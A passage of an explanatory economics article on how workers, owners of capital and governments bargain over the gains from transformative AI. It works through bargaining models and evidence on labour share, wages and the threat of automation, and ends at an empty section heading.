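# Bargaining power of labour, capital and states over the gains from transformative AI

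## The gains from AI and who claims them

Transformative AI is AI that can do most or all economically valuable work and that changes the economy at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. If it comes, it could greatly raise output while lowering wages. Bargaining power over the gains is the ability to get a larger share of that extra output by threatening to withhold something others need. Workers can withhold their labour, owners can withhold their money and machines, and governments can refuse permits or stop exports.

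Some economists define transformative AI by the abilities of the machines alone. In *Introduction for “The Economics of Transformative AI”*, Agrawal, Brynjolfsson and Korinek say they told contributors to a 2025 conference to assume a "country of geniuses in a data center". The phrase, from Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, means millions of systems that are as good as the best human minds at nearly every kind of thinking and 10 to 100 times as fast. The economic effects need a separate test because they may lag well behind the abilities. Ben Jones, one of the contributors, argued that even with unlimited machine intelligence, research would still have to wait for physical experiments, regulators and the people who have to adopt the results.

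### One firm, before and after AI

A hypothetical bookkeeping firm has 100 staff, and its clients pay it $12 million a year. It spends $2 million on premises, software and other supplies, which leaves $10 million of income to divide between staff and owners. Staff get $6 million, or $60,000 each, and the owners get $4 million before tax. The labour share is the part of a firm's or country's income that goes to pay for work, which is 60% in this firm.

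Now suppose the firm broke up. Staff could find similar jobs at $50,000, or $5 million in total, and the owners could sell up and earn $3 million a year by investing the money elsewhere. The two sides would then make $8 million between them, $2 million less than the $10 million they make together. That $2 million is the surplus, which is what the parties produce by cooperating minus what they could get in total without a deal. Any salary between $50,000 and $70,000 leaves both sides at least as well off as parting, but these figures don't determine where in that range the salary ends up.

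In economics, rent is income above the minimum needed to keep a worker, an asset or a firm in its present use. A bookkeeper who earns $60,000 but would stay for $50,000 receives $10,000 in rent, and the firm's owners together receive $1 million in rent. The two sides bargain over rent because one can take it from the other without driving the other away.

The firm then licenses an AI system for $1 million a year. The same 100 people can now do a third more work, worth $16 million at the old charges. But rival firms have licensed the same system, so the firm lowers its charges and bills $15 million. It also gives everyone a $5,000 raise.

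| $ million a year | Before AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Clients pay | 12 | 15 |
| Supplies | 2 | 2 |
| AI licence | 0 | 1 |
| Income left to divide | 10 | 12 |
| Wages | 6 | 6.5 |
| Profit before tax | 4 | 5.5 |
| Tax on profit at 20% | 0.8 | 1.1 |
| Labour share | 60% | 54% |

Every bookkeeper is better paid than before, and the labour share has still dropped by about six points.

### Four routes from a gain to a person

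The AI system added $4 million of work, valued at the old prices. Staff got $0.5 million of that in higher wages, clients got $1 million in lower prices, the tax office got $0.3 million, and the owners kept $1.2 million in extra profit. The AI vendor got the remaining $1 million, which it divides among its own staff, owners, suppliers and tax office. Wages, profits, prices and taxes are the four routes by which a gain in production reaches people.

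The technology determines very little of this division. If the clients had wanted no more bookkeeping than before, 75 people could have done it, leaving the owners $0.5 million better off and 25 bookkeepers out of work. Marciniak (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence as an Economic, Environmental, Geopolitical, and Social Transformation*, lists the same choices for real firms: a company may use the gain to raise pay or shorten hours, expand, or cut staff and keep the surplus. One of the experiments Marciniak reviews followed 5,172 customer-support agents, who resolved 15% more issues per hour with an AI assistant. This is good evidence of a productivity gain, but it doesn't show that wages will rise as a result. In a study of freelancers whose work AI text and image generators could imitate, both employment and earnings fell after those tools came out, while their clients presumably benefited.

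Companies' profits go to their owners in proportion to their stakes, and owners often gain before the profits arrive, because share prices rise when investors expect profits. Seven companies account for about two-fifths of the rise in the value of US public companies since ChatGPT came out in late 2022, according to *The AI Boom's Two Engines* (Furman, 2026). Their value more than tripled, while the rest of the market rose by about half.

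Lower prices differ from the other routes because nobody negotiates them on the consumer's behalf. The bookkeeping firm's clients gained without organising or threatening anything. If the firm had kept its old charges, a competitor with the same software would have undercut it, and each client could have switched on its own. Such gains can be large. Smith (2026), in *What the AI boom is doing for Americans*, cites research that found large benefits to consumers from online shopping and to households from good internet access. Some of the benefit does not come through prices at all, as with free digital goods and improvements in the quality of a service. Official output figures largely miss these, a problem covered in a chapter of Agrawal and colleagues' volume.

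Buyers don't gain from AI through lower prices when they have no alternative supplier. Susan Athey and Fiona Scott Morton, whose chapter Agrawal and colleagues summarise, modelled a country that imports AI from a supplier with monopoly power. Its workers can lose their jobs while their money buys less, and the country can end up worse off even though the AI raises productivity. Prices can also rise while AI infrastructure is being built. Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, a paper by Federal Reserve staff, found that demand from data centres had pushed up the prices of inputs such as memory chips, which means that people who need memory for other purposes also pay more.

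Taxes are the only way the gains can reach someone who does not work for the firm, own it or buy from it. This depends on a government that can tax the income and chooses to pass on the revenue. If the AI company in the example books its $1 million abroad, the bookkeepers' government may collect little tax on it.

### Labour, capital and states

Three names cover most of the claimants, and all three are shorthand for groups whose members often want different things.

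Labour means people who live mainly by selling their work. Some belong to unions, which can strike and sign contracts that bind the employer. Most workers in the United States negotiate alone or not at all, and freelancers have no employer to negotiate with. Workers also have different interests. A contract that protects current staff does not help a graduate whom the firm decides not to hire, and an engineer who makes memory chips profits from the AI boom while an illustrator loses commissions to it. Many workers also own shares through their pensions, so they may recover some of their lost wages as profit, though usually only a small part.

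Capital means the owners of productive assets, and in AI they form a chain. Chip makers sell processors to cloud companies, which rent out computing capacity over the internet to laboratories such as OpenAI and Anthropic. The laboratories train AI models and sell access to them. Shareholders and lenders finance all of these companies. A laboratory receives the bookkeeping firm's licence fee and spends much of it on compute, the chips and data-centre capacity used to train and run AI. Each company's revenue is the next one's cost, so the owners of capital have much to dispute among themselves.

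The chain of companies behind AI is getting longer as capital spending grows. Van Nieuwerburgh (2026), in *Financing the AI Buildout*, puts the combined capital spending of Oracle, Microsoft, Amazon, Meta and Alphabet at about $97 billion in 2020 and more than $400 billion in 2025. Projections for 2026 exceed $800 billion, which for the first time is more than the five companies' operating cash flow, so they are turning to outside funding. Property developers, infrastructure funds and private equity firms put up part of the money, banks and private lenders supply debt, and the companies that use the chips own the buildings less and less often. Some firms hold several positions at once, and Marciniak notes that one company can be supplier, investor and competitor to the same customer.

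States can play at least three roles in the AI industry. A home state, where an AI company has its headquarters, has the strongest legal hold over the company. A host state has data centres on its land and electricity grid. In Ireland, data centres accounted for 22% of national electricity demand in 2024. An exporting state sells chips, memory or the machines that make them, as Taiwan, South Korea and the Netherlands do. The United States is both a home and a host state. Most countries play none of these roles and only buy AI services.

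### Three questions that people run together

There are three questions about the gains from AI: how large they are, who receives them if nobody acts to change the division, and who could force a different one. For the bookkeeping firm, the gains are $4 million, and the right-hand column of the table shows who receives them if nobody acts. The staff could perhaps force a different division if a strike in the tax season would cost the owners enough. Bargaining theory deals with how strong such threats are.

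How large the gains from AI will be and who will get them are separate questions. Someone can believe that AI will make the world many times richer but that workers will get almost none of the gains, or that the gains will be modest but unions will be strong enough to win workers a share. The default division depends on property law, contracts and tax rates that earlier political fights settled.

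Confusion arises mostly when people treat evidence about the default division, usually the labour share, as evidence about power. In the bookkeeping firm the labour share fell from 60% to 54%, but only about four points of that fall came from a worse bargain. The share would have fallen to 58% even if staff and owners had kept splitting the surplus half and half, because the firm's income grew and the pay on offer elsewhere did not. The firm had $12 million to divide, and staff and owners could have made a combined $8 million elsewhere, so the surplus was $4 million. Staff would have received the $5 million they could earn elsewhere plus half the surplus, or $7 million of the $12 million.

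### Where things stood in late 2026

Investment in AI was high, but the measured gains were still small. By Furman's count, spending on data centres and their equipment was roughly $840 billion a year, about 2.5% of US gross domestic product (GDP). Van Nieuwerburgh projects an average of 3.6% of GDP over 2025–2032, a larger share than canals, railways or the telecommunications boom took. This spending is a cost that investors hope to earn back.

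Furman, an economist who chaired Barack Obama's Council of Economic Advisers, estimated how much building AI had changed the US economy by running the Federal Reserve's main economic model with and without the spending above its earlier trend. This extra spending had reached 1.3% of GDP by the third quarter of 2026, but in the model it raised GDP by only about 0.3%. The effect was small because Furman assumed that 75% of the extra spending went on imports such as chips, which add to the exporting country's output. Including the stock-market boom, which made people feel richer, brought the effect to about 0.6%. The simulation leaves out any gains from using AI at work. Furman called the signs of such gains "debatable and not large", and he notes that his results come from only one model.

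Carollo and colleagues, who did most of their analysis by June 2026, also found that AI had small effects on jobs and productivity. The Bureau of Labor Statistics reported in *Productivity and Costs* (2026) that output per hour had grown 2.2% a year since late 2019, the same as the average since 1947. The national accounts had shown no change on the scale of the Industrial Revolution.

AI's effect on jobs may show up first in hiring. *1m+ missing jobs* (Irwin and Brown, 2026) reports a November study by two research groups, the Burning Glass Institute and RAISE US, which found 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs in the United States than the 2005–2019 trend would predict, a shortfall of 4% to 5%. White-collar employment had dropped by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy added 4.4 million jobs. The shortfall came mostly from employers hiring fewer people rather than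 from layoffs. In industries that use AI widely, the share of job advertisements for beginners was 3% to 8% below its recent average, while across the wider economy it had hardly moved. The researchers also point to higher interest rates and the end of a pandemic hiring spree, and the estimated shortfall depends heavily on which past trend is extended. If AI is the cause, the people who lose out are in a weak bargaining position because they have no employer to strike against.

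Workers received 53.0% of the output of US businesses outside farming in the third quarter of 2026, the lowest share since the Bureau of Labor Statistics series began in 1947. Over the year, output per hour had risen 2.1%, while hourly pay had risen 1.0% after inflation. A broader Commerce Department measure, employees' pay and benefits as a share of the income of the whole economy, stood at 49.6%, and 2026 was on track to be the only year since 1929 below half, according to Main Street Independent's *Workers' share of US income falls to 49.6% in third quarter* (2026). Corporate profits reached a record share in the same quarter, according to the International Business Times article *Workers Are Getting Their Smallest Share of America's Growing Economy* (2026).

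At least nine of the roughly thirteen percentage points that the US labour share has lost since 1960 went before ChatGPT existed, so AI is a poor explanation for most of the decline. Some models of transformative AI do have the share heading towards zero. *U.S. workers' share of national income falls to a new low* (Phillips, 2026) traces the business measure from 66.2% in late 1960 to 53.7% in early 2026, a figure that predates the latest revision of the data. The share had already been between 54% and 57% for most of the time since 2010. Phillips sees a marked worsening of labour's bargaining position in the latest fall. Economists disagree about the longer decline, and their explanations include weaker bargaining power, automation and changes in how statisticians record business income, according to the International Business Times' *American Workers Are Getting The Smallest Share Of Economic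 Output* (2026).

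## What makes a party's bargaining position strong or weak

The even split of the bookkeeping firm's surplus was only an assumption. Economists have two main theories of what determines the split. In one, each side's share depends on what it would get if the deal fell through for good. In the other, it depends on how much each side loses while the dispute lasts. If a firm could replace a worker with a mediocre AI system, the worker's pay would fall under the first theory but usually not under the second.

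### Outside options

A party's outside option is what it gets if it walks away for good and deals with someone else or uses a substitute. The mathematician John Nash introduced the usual way of turning outside options into a price in *The Bargaining Problem* (1950). He considered two parties, such as an employer and a union, who can gain by working together but have to agree on how to share the gain.

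Nash listed four conditions that a reasonable settlement should meet, rather than describing the haggling. The parties should not settle on terms if other terms would make both better off. Two parties in the same position should gain equally. If the parties would choose a settlement from a set of options, they should still choose it when some of the other options are removed. The units in which each side measures its satisfaction should not affect the settlement. The only rule that meets all four conditions is to choose the settlement with the largest product of the two sides' gains over having no deal.

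Suppose a worker and a firm together produce 100, in thousands of dollars a year. The worker could earn 40 elsewhere, and the firm would make nothing without the worker, so they have a surplus of 60 to share. The product of their gains is highest when each gains 30, at 900, compared with 800 if the worker gains 20 and the firm 40. The wage is therefore 40 + 30 = 70.

Later economists added a bargaining weight, which is the fraction of the surplus that a party receives on top of its outside option:

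wage = worker's option + weight × (output − worker's option − firm's option)

Nash assumed that both sides bargain equally well, which amounts to a weight of 0.5.

Now suppose the firm could buy an AI system that would earn it a profit of 30 if the worker left. The surplus shrinks from 60 to 30 and the wage falls to 40 + 0.5 × 30 = 55, even though the firm has not bought the system and the worker produces as much as before. Models in which firms decide how much to automate start from this effect. If other employers can get the same system, the other jobs open to the worker will also pay less. If this lowers the worker's outside option to 20, the surplus is 50 and the wage is 20 + 0.5 × 50 = 45.

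The weight of 0.5 is probably too high for ordinary employees. *Wages and the Value of Nonemployment* (Jäger, Schoefer and colleagues, 2020) averages studies of how pay changes when a firm becomes more productive, and finds that workers get about 10 cents of each extra dollar. In the formula that is a weight of 0.1, and the three wages become 46, 43 and 25. The AI system in the worker's own firm lowers the wage by 3, and the fall in pay elsewhere lowers it by another 18. When workers have little bargaining weight, their wages depend more on pay elsewhere than on their own employer's use of AI.

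Nash's rule measures gains in satisfaction, which hurts a party that badly needs a deal. Suppose the worker's satisfaction grows only with the square root of the money gained above 40, so that the first few thousand dollars matter most, while the firm cares only about money. In the original case, the product of the two gains in satisfaction is then largest when the worker gains 20 and the firm 40, so the wage is 60 instead of 70. The exact figure depends on which conditions one finds reasonable. *Other Solutions to Nash's Bargaining Problem* (Kalai and Smorodinsky, 1975) starts from a different set of conditions and derives a rule that gives each side the same fraction of the largest gain in satisfaction it could have hoped for. That rule sets the needy worker's wage at about 63.

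The formula also assumes that each side knows exactly what the other wants, so nobody bluffs and there is no reason for a deal to fail by mistake. And it assumes that neither side can harm the other without its consent, which rules out much of what unions and governments do when they bargain.

### When a threat to leave is empty

There is a problem with the wage of 55. Suppose the worker holds out for 60 and the firm threatens to switch to the AI system, which would bring it 30. Paying 60 would leave the firm 40, so it would be 10 worse off if it carried out its threat, and the worker knows this. It is therefore unclear why the threat should lower the wage.

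Rubinstein's *Perfect Equilibrium in a Bargaining Model* (1982) models two players who take turns proposing how to divide a pie, with a delay after each refusal. Suppose the pie is worth 100, the delay is a week, and waiting a week makes any sum worth 1% less to both players. Let *x* be the amount a player can keep when proposing. A player who refuses today can propose next week and keep *x*, which is worth 0.99*x* today. Today's proposer therefore has to offer 0.99*x* and keeps 100 − 0.99*x*. Both players face the same situation when they propose, so *x* = 100 − 0.99*x*, which makes *x* about 50.25. As the gap between offers shrinks, the small advantage of going first disappears and the players split the pie evenly.

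The even split comes from equal patience. If each week of delay reduces the value of a deal by 2% for the worker and 1% for the firm, the worker gets only about a third of the gains. The split can be even more unequal if each side pays a fixed sum for every round of talks. In that case, a side that makes the first offer and has the lower cost takes all the gains, even if the two costs are nearly the same. Small differences in the ability to wait can therefore matter a great deal, and a single employee with rent due is usually less patient than a company.

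In this game, an outside option affects the split only if it is better than the share a party could get from the threat of delay alone. Economists call this the outside-option principle. With equal patience, the firm can already expect 50 of the 100. If an AI system would bring it 30, the wage stays at 50, because the firm would never choose 30 over 50. If the system would bring it 55, the firm will leave unless it gets at least 55, so the wage drops to 45. Similarly, the option of another job at 40 does not raise the worker's wage above 50.

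| Worker's option | Firm's option | Wage if outside options set the split | Wage if delay sets the split |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 0 | 70 | 50 |
| 40 | 30 | 55 | 50 |
| 20 | 30 | 45 | 50 |
| 40 | 55 | 42.5 | 45 |
| 60 | 0 | 80 | 60 |

Which wage is right depends on why the parties want to settle. *The Nash Bargaining Solution in Economic Modelling* (Binmore, Rubinstein and Wolinsky, 1986) compares two reasons. If the parties settle because waiting is costly, Nash's rule still works, but the gains have to be measured from what each side receives during the dispute. If they settle because the talks might collapse for good, the gains have to be measured from what each side would have after the collapse, which depends on its outside options. A firm that is already running a trial of the AI system, and might lose interest in the talks, is closer to the second case, so its staff may lose pay even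 if the system does their work worse than they do.

### Living through a dispute

The most influential application of this idea to wages is Hall and Milgrom's *The Limited Influence of Unemployment on the Wage Bargain* (2007). In their example of General Motors and the United Auto Workers, neither side seriously considers that all the workers might resign or be discharged. Each side's bargaining position depends on how long it can hold out, so the union builds up a strike fund and the company builds up stocks of cars. Hall and Milgrom conclude that a law making it costlier for General Motors to discharge its workers during a stoppage should have no effect on wages. They allow for exceptions in extreme circumstances, and a machine that could do nearly all of the work would be such an exception.

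A party's cost of delay is what it loses while a dispute lasts. AI can lower this cost for a firm well before it can permanently replace any workers. Under the outside-option principle, the system worth 30 made no difference as a permanent replacement. But if the firm can run it during a strike, the firm earns at a rate of 30 while the strikers earn nothing. The parties then split the remaining 70 equally, which gives the worker 35. The worker's other job pays 40, so the firm has to pay 40 to keep the worker, 10 less than before. Strike pay of 20 would bring the wage back up to 45.

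Most employees have little to bargain over. Hall and Milgrom estimate that a typical American job produces 636 days' worth of output over its whole life. The worker would accept pay worth as little as 616 days and receives 627, so the two sides are bargaining over 20 days, or about 3% of the total. This surplus is small because in an ordinary labour market the worker and the employer can replace each other fairly easily. Workers with rare skills, or with a union that can stop a whole plant, have far more to bargain over.

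Hall and Milgrom wanted to explain why unemployment swings so much over the business cycle. If wages fell sharply in bad times, employers would keep hiring and unemployment would hardly change. In the standard model, where outside options set the wage, changes in productivity produce only a quarter of the unemployment swings that Hall and Milgrom attribute to them in the data. Their own model produces the full swings, but this is weak evidence for it because they chose one of its key numbers, the chance that a job offer vanishes during the talks, to get that result.

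Rubinstein's model also cannot explain strikes, because both players foresee how the game would go and settle at once. The usual explanation for real strikes is that each side is unsure how long the other can last. The model also takes each side's losses during a dispute as given, but real parties can influence them. A union can strike or merely refuse overtime, and a firm can lock out its staff. Busch and Wen (1995), in *Perfect Equilibria in a Negotiation Model*, let the players choose their actions during the dispute and found that many outcomes can then be stable, in which case the theory does not predict a single wage.

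### A test in Austria

If pay depends on workers' outside options, meaning what they would get after quitting, a rise in unemployment benefits should raise the wages of people who have jobs. Jäger and colleagues tested this using four Austrian reforms, in 1976, 1985, 1989 and 2001, each of which raised benefits for people in some pay brackets but not others. The 1985 reform, for example, raised the maximum benefit by 29%, which helped only higher earners.

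Jäger and colleagues compared wage growth in the affected brackets with growth in nearby brackets, before and after each reform, using records on about 1.75 million workers. In the strictest version, they compared workers at the same firm in the same year. Austria suits the test well because people who quit can claim benefits after four weeks. In the United States, people who quit normally get no benefits, so raising benefits would do little to strengthen a threat to quit.

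The outside-option model predicts that benefits have a large effect on wages. A worker who leaves a job can expect to spend about a tenth of the following years on benefits. If the worker's bargaining weight is 0.1, an extra dollar of benefit directly raises the wage by about 9 cents. It also improves the worker's bargaining position with the next employer, which makes leaving more attractive and raises the predicted increase to 48 cents. Allowing for time out of work without benefits lowers the prediction to 24 cents.

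Wages hardly moved. For each extra dollar of benefit, they fell by an estimated 0.7 cents after one year and 1.4 cents after two. Neither estimate differs statistically from zero, and the data rule out a rise of more than about 3 cents. The result also held for people hired out of unemployment and for workers at high risk of losing their jobs. The outside-option model could fit these estimates only if workers already took nearly the whole surplus, which the figure of 10 cents in the dollar contradicts.

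Austrian workers seem to have room to bargain individually even though collective agreements cover about 95% of them, since average pay in manufacturing was more than 20% above the agreed minimums. Firms whose staff gained more from a reform also did not raise pay by nearly as much as predicted.

This is strong evidence against the simple formula, at least where the outside option is unemployment. It is weaker evidence for the delay theory. Someone negotiating a first contract while drawing benefits can hold out longer when benefits rise, so the delay theory also predicts some effect for people hired out of unemployment, but there was little. Other outside options may matter more, since Jäger and colleagues point to studies in which competing job offers do seem to raise pay. Nobody in Austria received a benefit so good that leaving was better than staying at the existing wage. An employer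 with an AI system that does the job better than the present staff would have an outside option better than the existing deal, and in that case both theories predict a pay cut.

### One worker's threat and a group's

If one of a firm's hundred bookkeepers quits, the firm loses only the output that person adds, called the marginal product, but if all hundred stop work, it loses everything that depends on bookkeeping. In the working paper *Organizational Design and Technology Choice with Nonbinding Contracts*, Stole and Zwiebel (1993) model how this affects pay. In their model, any employee can reopen pay talks at any time before production starts, and the firm and the employee then each get half of the gains from the employee staying.

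Suppose a firm produces 4 with one worker and 6 with two, and the workers could earn nothing elsewhere. With one worker, the two sides split the 4 evenly, so the wage is 2. With two workers, if one quits, the firm loses 2 of output and also has to pay the other worker 2, because it can't produce anything without them. Taking both losses into account, an even split gives each worker 1.33, so together they get 2.67 and the firm keeps 3.33. If the workers form a union, they can threaten to stop all production, and each side gets 3.

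The union is better for the workers here, but it can be worse when each worker is much more valuable with the other present. If one worker produces 2 and two produce 6, each can threaten to take away 4 of the 6 when they bargain separately, and they end up with 3.33 between them. A union would again get only 3, because it makes a single threat to withhold all 6. Workers who can replace each other therefore gain from a union, while workers whose different tasks make each other more productive can do better bargaining separately. If AI makes it easier for one employee to cover another's work, the case for a union gets stronger.

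Firms can respond by hiring people they don't need. In another of Stole and Zwiebel's examples, one worker produces 6, a second adds only 1, and each could earn 2 elsewhere, so it would be efficient to hire only one. But a single worker would get 4 and leave the firm 2, while two would get 2.33 each and leave the firm 2.33. The second worker costs more than twice what they add to output, but still raises the firm's profit because the firm can more easily do without the first. A firm might keep an AI system on hand for the same reason.

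The model assumes that the firm cannot bring in new people before production starts, for example because training takes a long time. *A Theory of the Firm with Non-binding Employment Contracts* (Wolinsky, 2000) studies the case where the firm can replace workers. The easier they are to replace, the less a threat to quit is worth. *Intra Firm Bargaining and Shapley Values* (Brügemann, Gautier and Menzio, 2018) finds that if the firm bargains with its workers one after another, earlier workers get more than later ones. An extra dollar for an early worker costs the firm less than a dollar, because it will then pay the later ones less. Pay is equal if a worker who turns down an offer has to go to the back of the queue.

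### Three parties at the table

The wages in the two-worker example match a general rule that Lloyd Shapley proposed in 1953. A party's Shapley value is what it would receive on average if the parties arrived one at a time in random order and each received whatever its arrival added to output. Like Nash's solution, it is the only rule that meets a short list of conditions, one of which is that parties in identical positions get equal amounts.

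This makes it possible to analyse labour, capital and a state together. Suppose all three can produce 100. Capital and the state can produce an amount *a* without labour, using data centres, power and AI. No other pair can produce anything, because production needs both capital's machines and the state's permits. The three can arrive in six possible orders. Labour adds something only in the two orders where it comes last, and it then adds 100 − *a*. Its average contribution is therefore (100 − *a*)/3.

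Suppose labour, capital and the state together produce 100, and capital and the state could produce *a* without labour. If AI can do nothing without people, *a* is 0 and each party gets 33.3. If AI can do most of the work and *a* is 80, labour gets 6.7, while capital and the state get 46.7 each. If *a* is 100, labour gets nothing. Total output is the same in all three cases. The value of *a* depends on law as well as technology. If no AI-written diagnosis counted without a doctor's signature, doctors could still block all output, however good the AI was.

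A party is also weaker when someone else can take its place. Suppose AI does all the work, so labour drops out, and either of two identical countries can supply the land and power. Capital now gets the full 100 unless it arrives first, so it averages 66.7 and each country averages 16.7. The countries would probably get even less, because they can undercut each other. If one asks for 16.7, the other can offer the same site for 10, and the first can then come down to 5. Open competition would leave capital nearly everything. If the two countries bargained as one, they would get 50 between them.

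Parties that need each other, by contrast, lose by joining forces. If capital and the state bargained with labour as a single party when *a* is 0, labour would get 50 instead of 33.3, because their two vetoes would become one. When *a* is 80, labour would get 10 instead of 6.7.

The Shapley value rests on some unrealistic assumptions. It assumes that everyone knows what each combination of parties could produce, and it gives equal weight to every order in which the parties could join, even if some are quicker or better organised. It also treats the state as a supplier that can only agree or refuse, whereas a government can raise a tax or change the law after the others have made their deal, without their consent.

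### Hold-up

Timing matters most when one side has to spend money first. Hold-up means demanding better terms after the other side has made an investment it cannot withdraw. Suppose a company can build a data centre for 60 that will earn 100 over its life, provided the host state keeps the power on. If the two agree before construction to split the net gain of 40 evenly, each gains 20. Once the data centre is built, the company cannot recover the 60, and the state can threaten the whole 100 by cutting off the power. An even split of the 100 then gives the company 50, which is 10 less than it spent.

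A company that expects this does not build, and both sides lose the 20 they could have had. Investors therefore ask for long contracts and for money or guarantees in advance. They are also better protected if they can move what they bought. If the company could ship its chips abroad and earn 70 there, the state would have to leave it at least 70, and the project would be profitable. Buildings and grid connections give no such protection because they can't be moved.

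Workers can hold up a firm in the same way. Stole and Zwiebel found that when staff can reopen pay talks, a firm buys less machinery than would be efficient if the machinery makes each extra worker more valuable, because part of the return will go to the staff. Firms can also hold up workers. Someone who spends a year learning a system that only one employer uses has to rely on that employer to pay for it afterwards, because the skill is worth nothing elsewhere. In Stole and Zwiebel's model, the two sides end up sharing the cost of such training equally.

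## How the option to automate lowers pay before jobs are lost

A firm can pay less for a job it could automate, even if it never does, as when the wage in the Nash example fell from 70 to 55. Economists call this the threat effect. Once a machine or program can do the work at a cost the firm can afford, a worker who knows or suspects this settles for less. The firm then keeps the worker, who is a better deal than the machine at the new wage. Counts of layoffs or robots don't capture this loss of pay.

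### Unfilled jobs and robots

Leduc and Liu (2024), in *Automation, Bargaining Power, and Labor Market Fluctuations*, argue that the threat effect holds down wages across an economy. An early draft, *Robots or Workers?* (2020), sets out the model, in which the cost of automating an unfilled job varies randomly from period to period. If the cost is low enough, the firm installs a robot and stops looking for a worker. Otherwise it advertises the job and, if it finds someone, bargains with them over the wage. If it finds nobody, the job stays open, and the firm may be able to automate it cheaply in the next period.

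An unfilled job is therefore worth something to the firm, and that value is its fallback if wage talks fail. In the Nash example, suppose the firm has a one-in-ten chance of being able to install the system that would earn it 30. Its fallback is then worth 3, and the wage is 68.5 instead of 70. If the chance rises to one in two, the fallback is worth 15 and the wage drops to 62.5. Wages can therefore fall at all firms even if few of them automate.

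Leduc and Liu wrote *Automation, Bargaining Power, and Labor Market Fluctuations* to explain why American wages respond so little when employers are short of staff. In their model, automation is most profitable in booms, so firms have a better alternative to hiring just when workers could otherwise ask for more. Between 1985 and 2018, the number of vacancies per unemployed person swung about 40 times as much as real wages did. The model in the 2020 draft reproduces that ratio because Leduc and Liu fitted it to these data. Without automation, the ratio drops to about 9. In the 2023 version, removing the threat of automation lowers the ratio by only 36%, less than half the drop in the 2020 draft.

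The San Francisco Fed's *Are Workers Losing to Robots?* (2019), a summary for general readers, also attributes part of the fall in the labour share to automation. According to BNN Bloomberg's *Robots are hurting U.S. workers' wages, regional Fed study finds*, the share fell from 63% in 2000 to about 56%. In the model, it would have fallen only to about 59.5% without automation, so automation accounts for about half of the fall. That half includes income from jobs that robots took, so it overstates what workers lost through the threat of automation alone.

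The option to automate can also help workers. It makes vacancies more valuable to firms, so firms create more of them, and employment can rise even while robots take some jobs. The 2023 version tests this on 15 US industries. When computers became cheaper, vacancies rose more and unemployment fell more in the industries with the most automatable work. This supports the model's account of hiring but doesn't test its account of wages.

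That account assumes a better fallback for the firm always lowers pay. The delay theory and the Austrian evidence both give reason to doubt this, so the threat effect needs direct evidence on pay.

### Pay under threat from computers and robots

Arnoud (2019), in *Automation Threat and Wage Bargaining*, looked for this effect by combining the Current Population Survey, the US government's monthly household survey, with Carl Frey and Michael Osborne's index of how easily computers could take over each occupation. Wages grew more slowly in the more automatable occupations, after allowing for differences between their workers. The effect was larger where unions were stronger, and an extra year of experience added less to pay where the threat of automation was greater.

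The union result fits the wage formula, since workers who get little of the surplus have little to lose from the threat of automation. The result on experience also makes sense, because people who have spent years learning one occupation can't easily leave it. But this is a comparison between occupations, and employers may simply want fewer people in occupations that computers can do. The index can't distinguish firms that are able to automate from firms that already need fewer staff.

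*Automation Threat and Labor Market Power* (Byambasuren, 2025) measures employers' power in Germany more directly. Using a survey of manufacturing plants from 1997 to 2018, it estimates how much revenue an extra worker adds to a plant and compares that with the wage. The bigger the gap, the more power the employer has to hold pay down. Workers get 79 cents of each extra euro of revenue at the average plant and 89 cents at the median plant.

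Byambasuren measured the threat of automation by region rather than by plant, since workers can fear robots that their own employer hasn't bought. A region has high exposure if its industries use many robots. Firms may install robots where wages are already unusual, so Byambasuren predicted each region's exposure from robot use in other rich European countries. A region with many car plants then counts as exposed when foreign car makers automate, regardless of local pay. Exposure raised employers' power over workers in routine jobs, but only in parts of East Germany where unions were weak and workers had trouble moving to other jobs.

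Arnoud found a larger effect where unions were strong, while Byambasuren found a larger effect where they were weak. Both can be right, because a union gives its members more pay to lose but may also make it harder for the firm to carry out its threat to automate. German works councils and seats on company boards give staff a say in how plants run, which American unions seldom have. Across German manufacturing as a whole, the gap between what workers add and what they earn has narrowed since 1997, so robots were not the only influence on it. Byambasuren also cites a French study that found information technology made little difference to bargaining power.

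The threat of automation can even raise pay. Another study Byambasuren describes covers American teamsters, who drove horse-drawn wagons, when motor trucks were about to replace them. Young people avoided the trade, so employers had to pay newcomers more. The threat should therefore hurt experienced workers most, because they have already chosen their trade.

### Firms automate the jobs that pay above market

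Under the threat effect, workers keep their jobs at lower pay. Others lose both the job and the extra pay, and Acemoglu and Restrepo's *Automation and Rent Dissipation* (2024, revised 2025) shows why firms pick out the well-paid jobs. Suppose a worker earns $27 an hour but would earn, and produce, only $20 an hour elsewhere. The $7 difference is rent. A machine that does the same work for $24 an hour saves the firm $3. The worker moves to the $20 job and loses $7. The economy is $4 an hour worse off, because it spends $24 on a machine to free a worker who then produces $20.

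If the machine costs $18, the firm saves $9, of which $7 is a transfer from the worker and only $2 is a real gain in productivity. A firm that compares the machine's cost with the wage counts both as savings, and the jobs where the saving looks largest are often the ones with the most rent. Acemoglu and Restrepo call the loss of these jobs rent dissipation. They don't count high pay for scarce skills or dangerous conditions as rent.

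With the $24 machine, the two sides could avoid the waste if the worker offered to stay for $23. This is the threat effect again, but here both sides do better than under automation, since the firm would save more and the worker would lose $4 instead of $7. Acemoglu and Restrepo assume that pay doesn't adjust like this. It may be kept high by a national union contract, a licensing rule, or an employer's policy of paying extra so that staff work hard. How much waste automation causes therefore depends on whether workers and firms can renegotiate pay.

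The US data from 1980 to 2016 contain two signs of rent dissipation. Among groups of workers whose tasks firms automated, the biggest pay losses fell between the 70th and 95th percentiles of the group, where people with unusually good jobs for their qualifications would be. If automation had only reduced demand for these workers, the losses would have been more even across the group. Acemoglu and Restrepo also looked at direct indicators of rent, such as low quit rates and large pay cuts after a layoff, and found that exposed groups moved out of high-rent jobs faster than others. On average, the jobs they lost had paid about 35% more than they could get elsewhere.

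Acemoglu and Restrepo estimate that automation accounts for 52% of the rise in pay inequality between demographic groups since 1980. Lower demand for the affected workers explains 42 of those 52 points, and lost rents explain the other 10. The cost savings from automation raised output per unit of labour and capital by 3% over 36 years, but the loss of high-rent jobs offset 60% to 90% of this, leaving a gain of 0.3% to 1.3%. These figures come from a model in which rents never adjust. If some workers kept their jobs by accepting lower pay, the productivity loss was smaller than estimated and more of the harm to workers came from pay cuts.

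### Wages and hiring since ChatGPT

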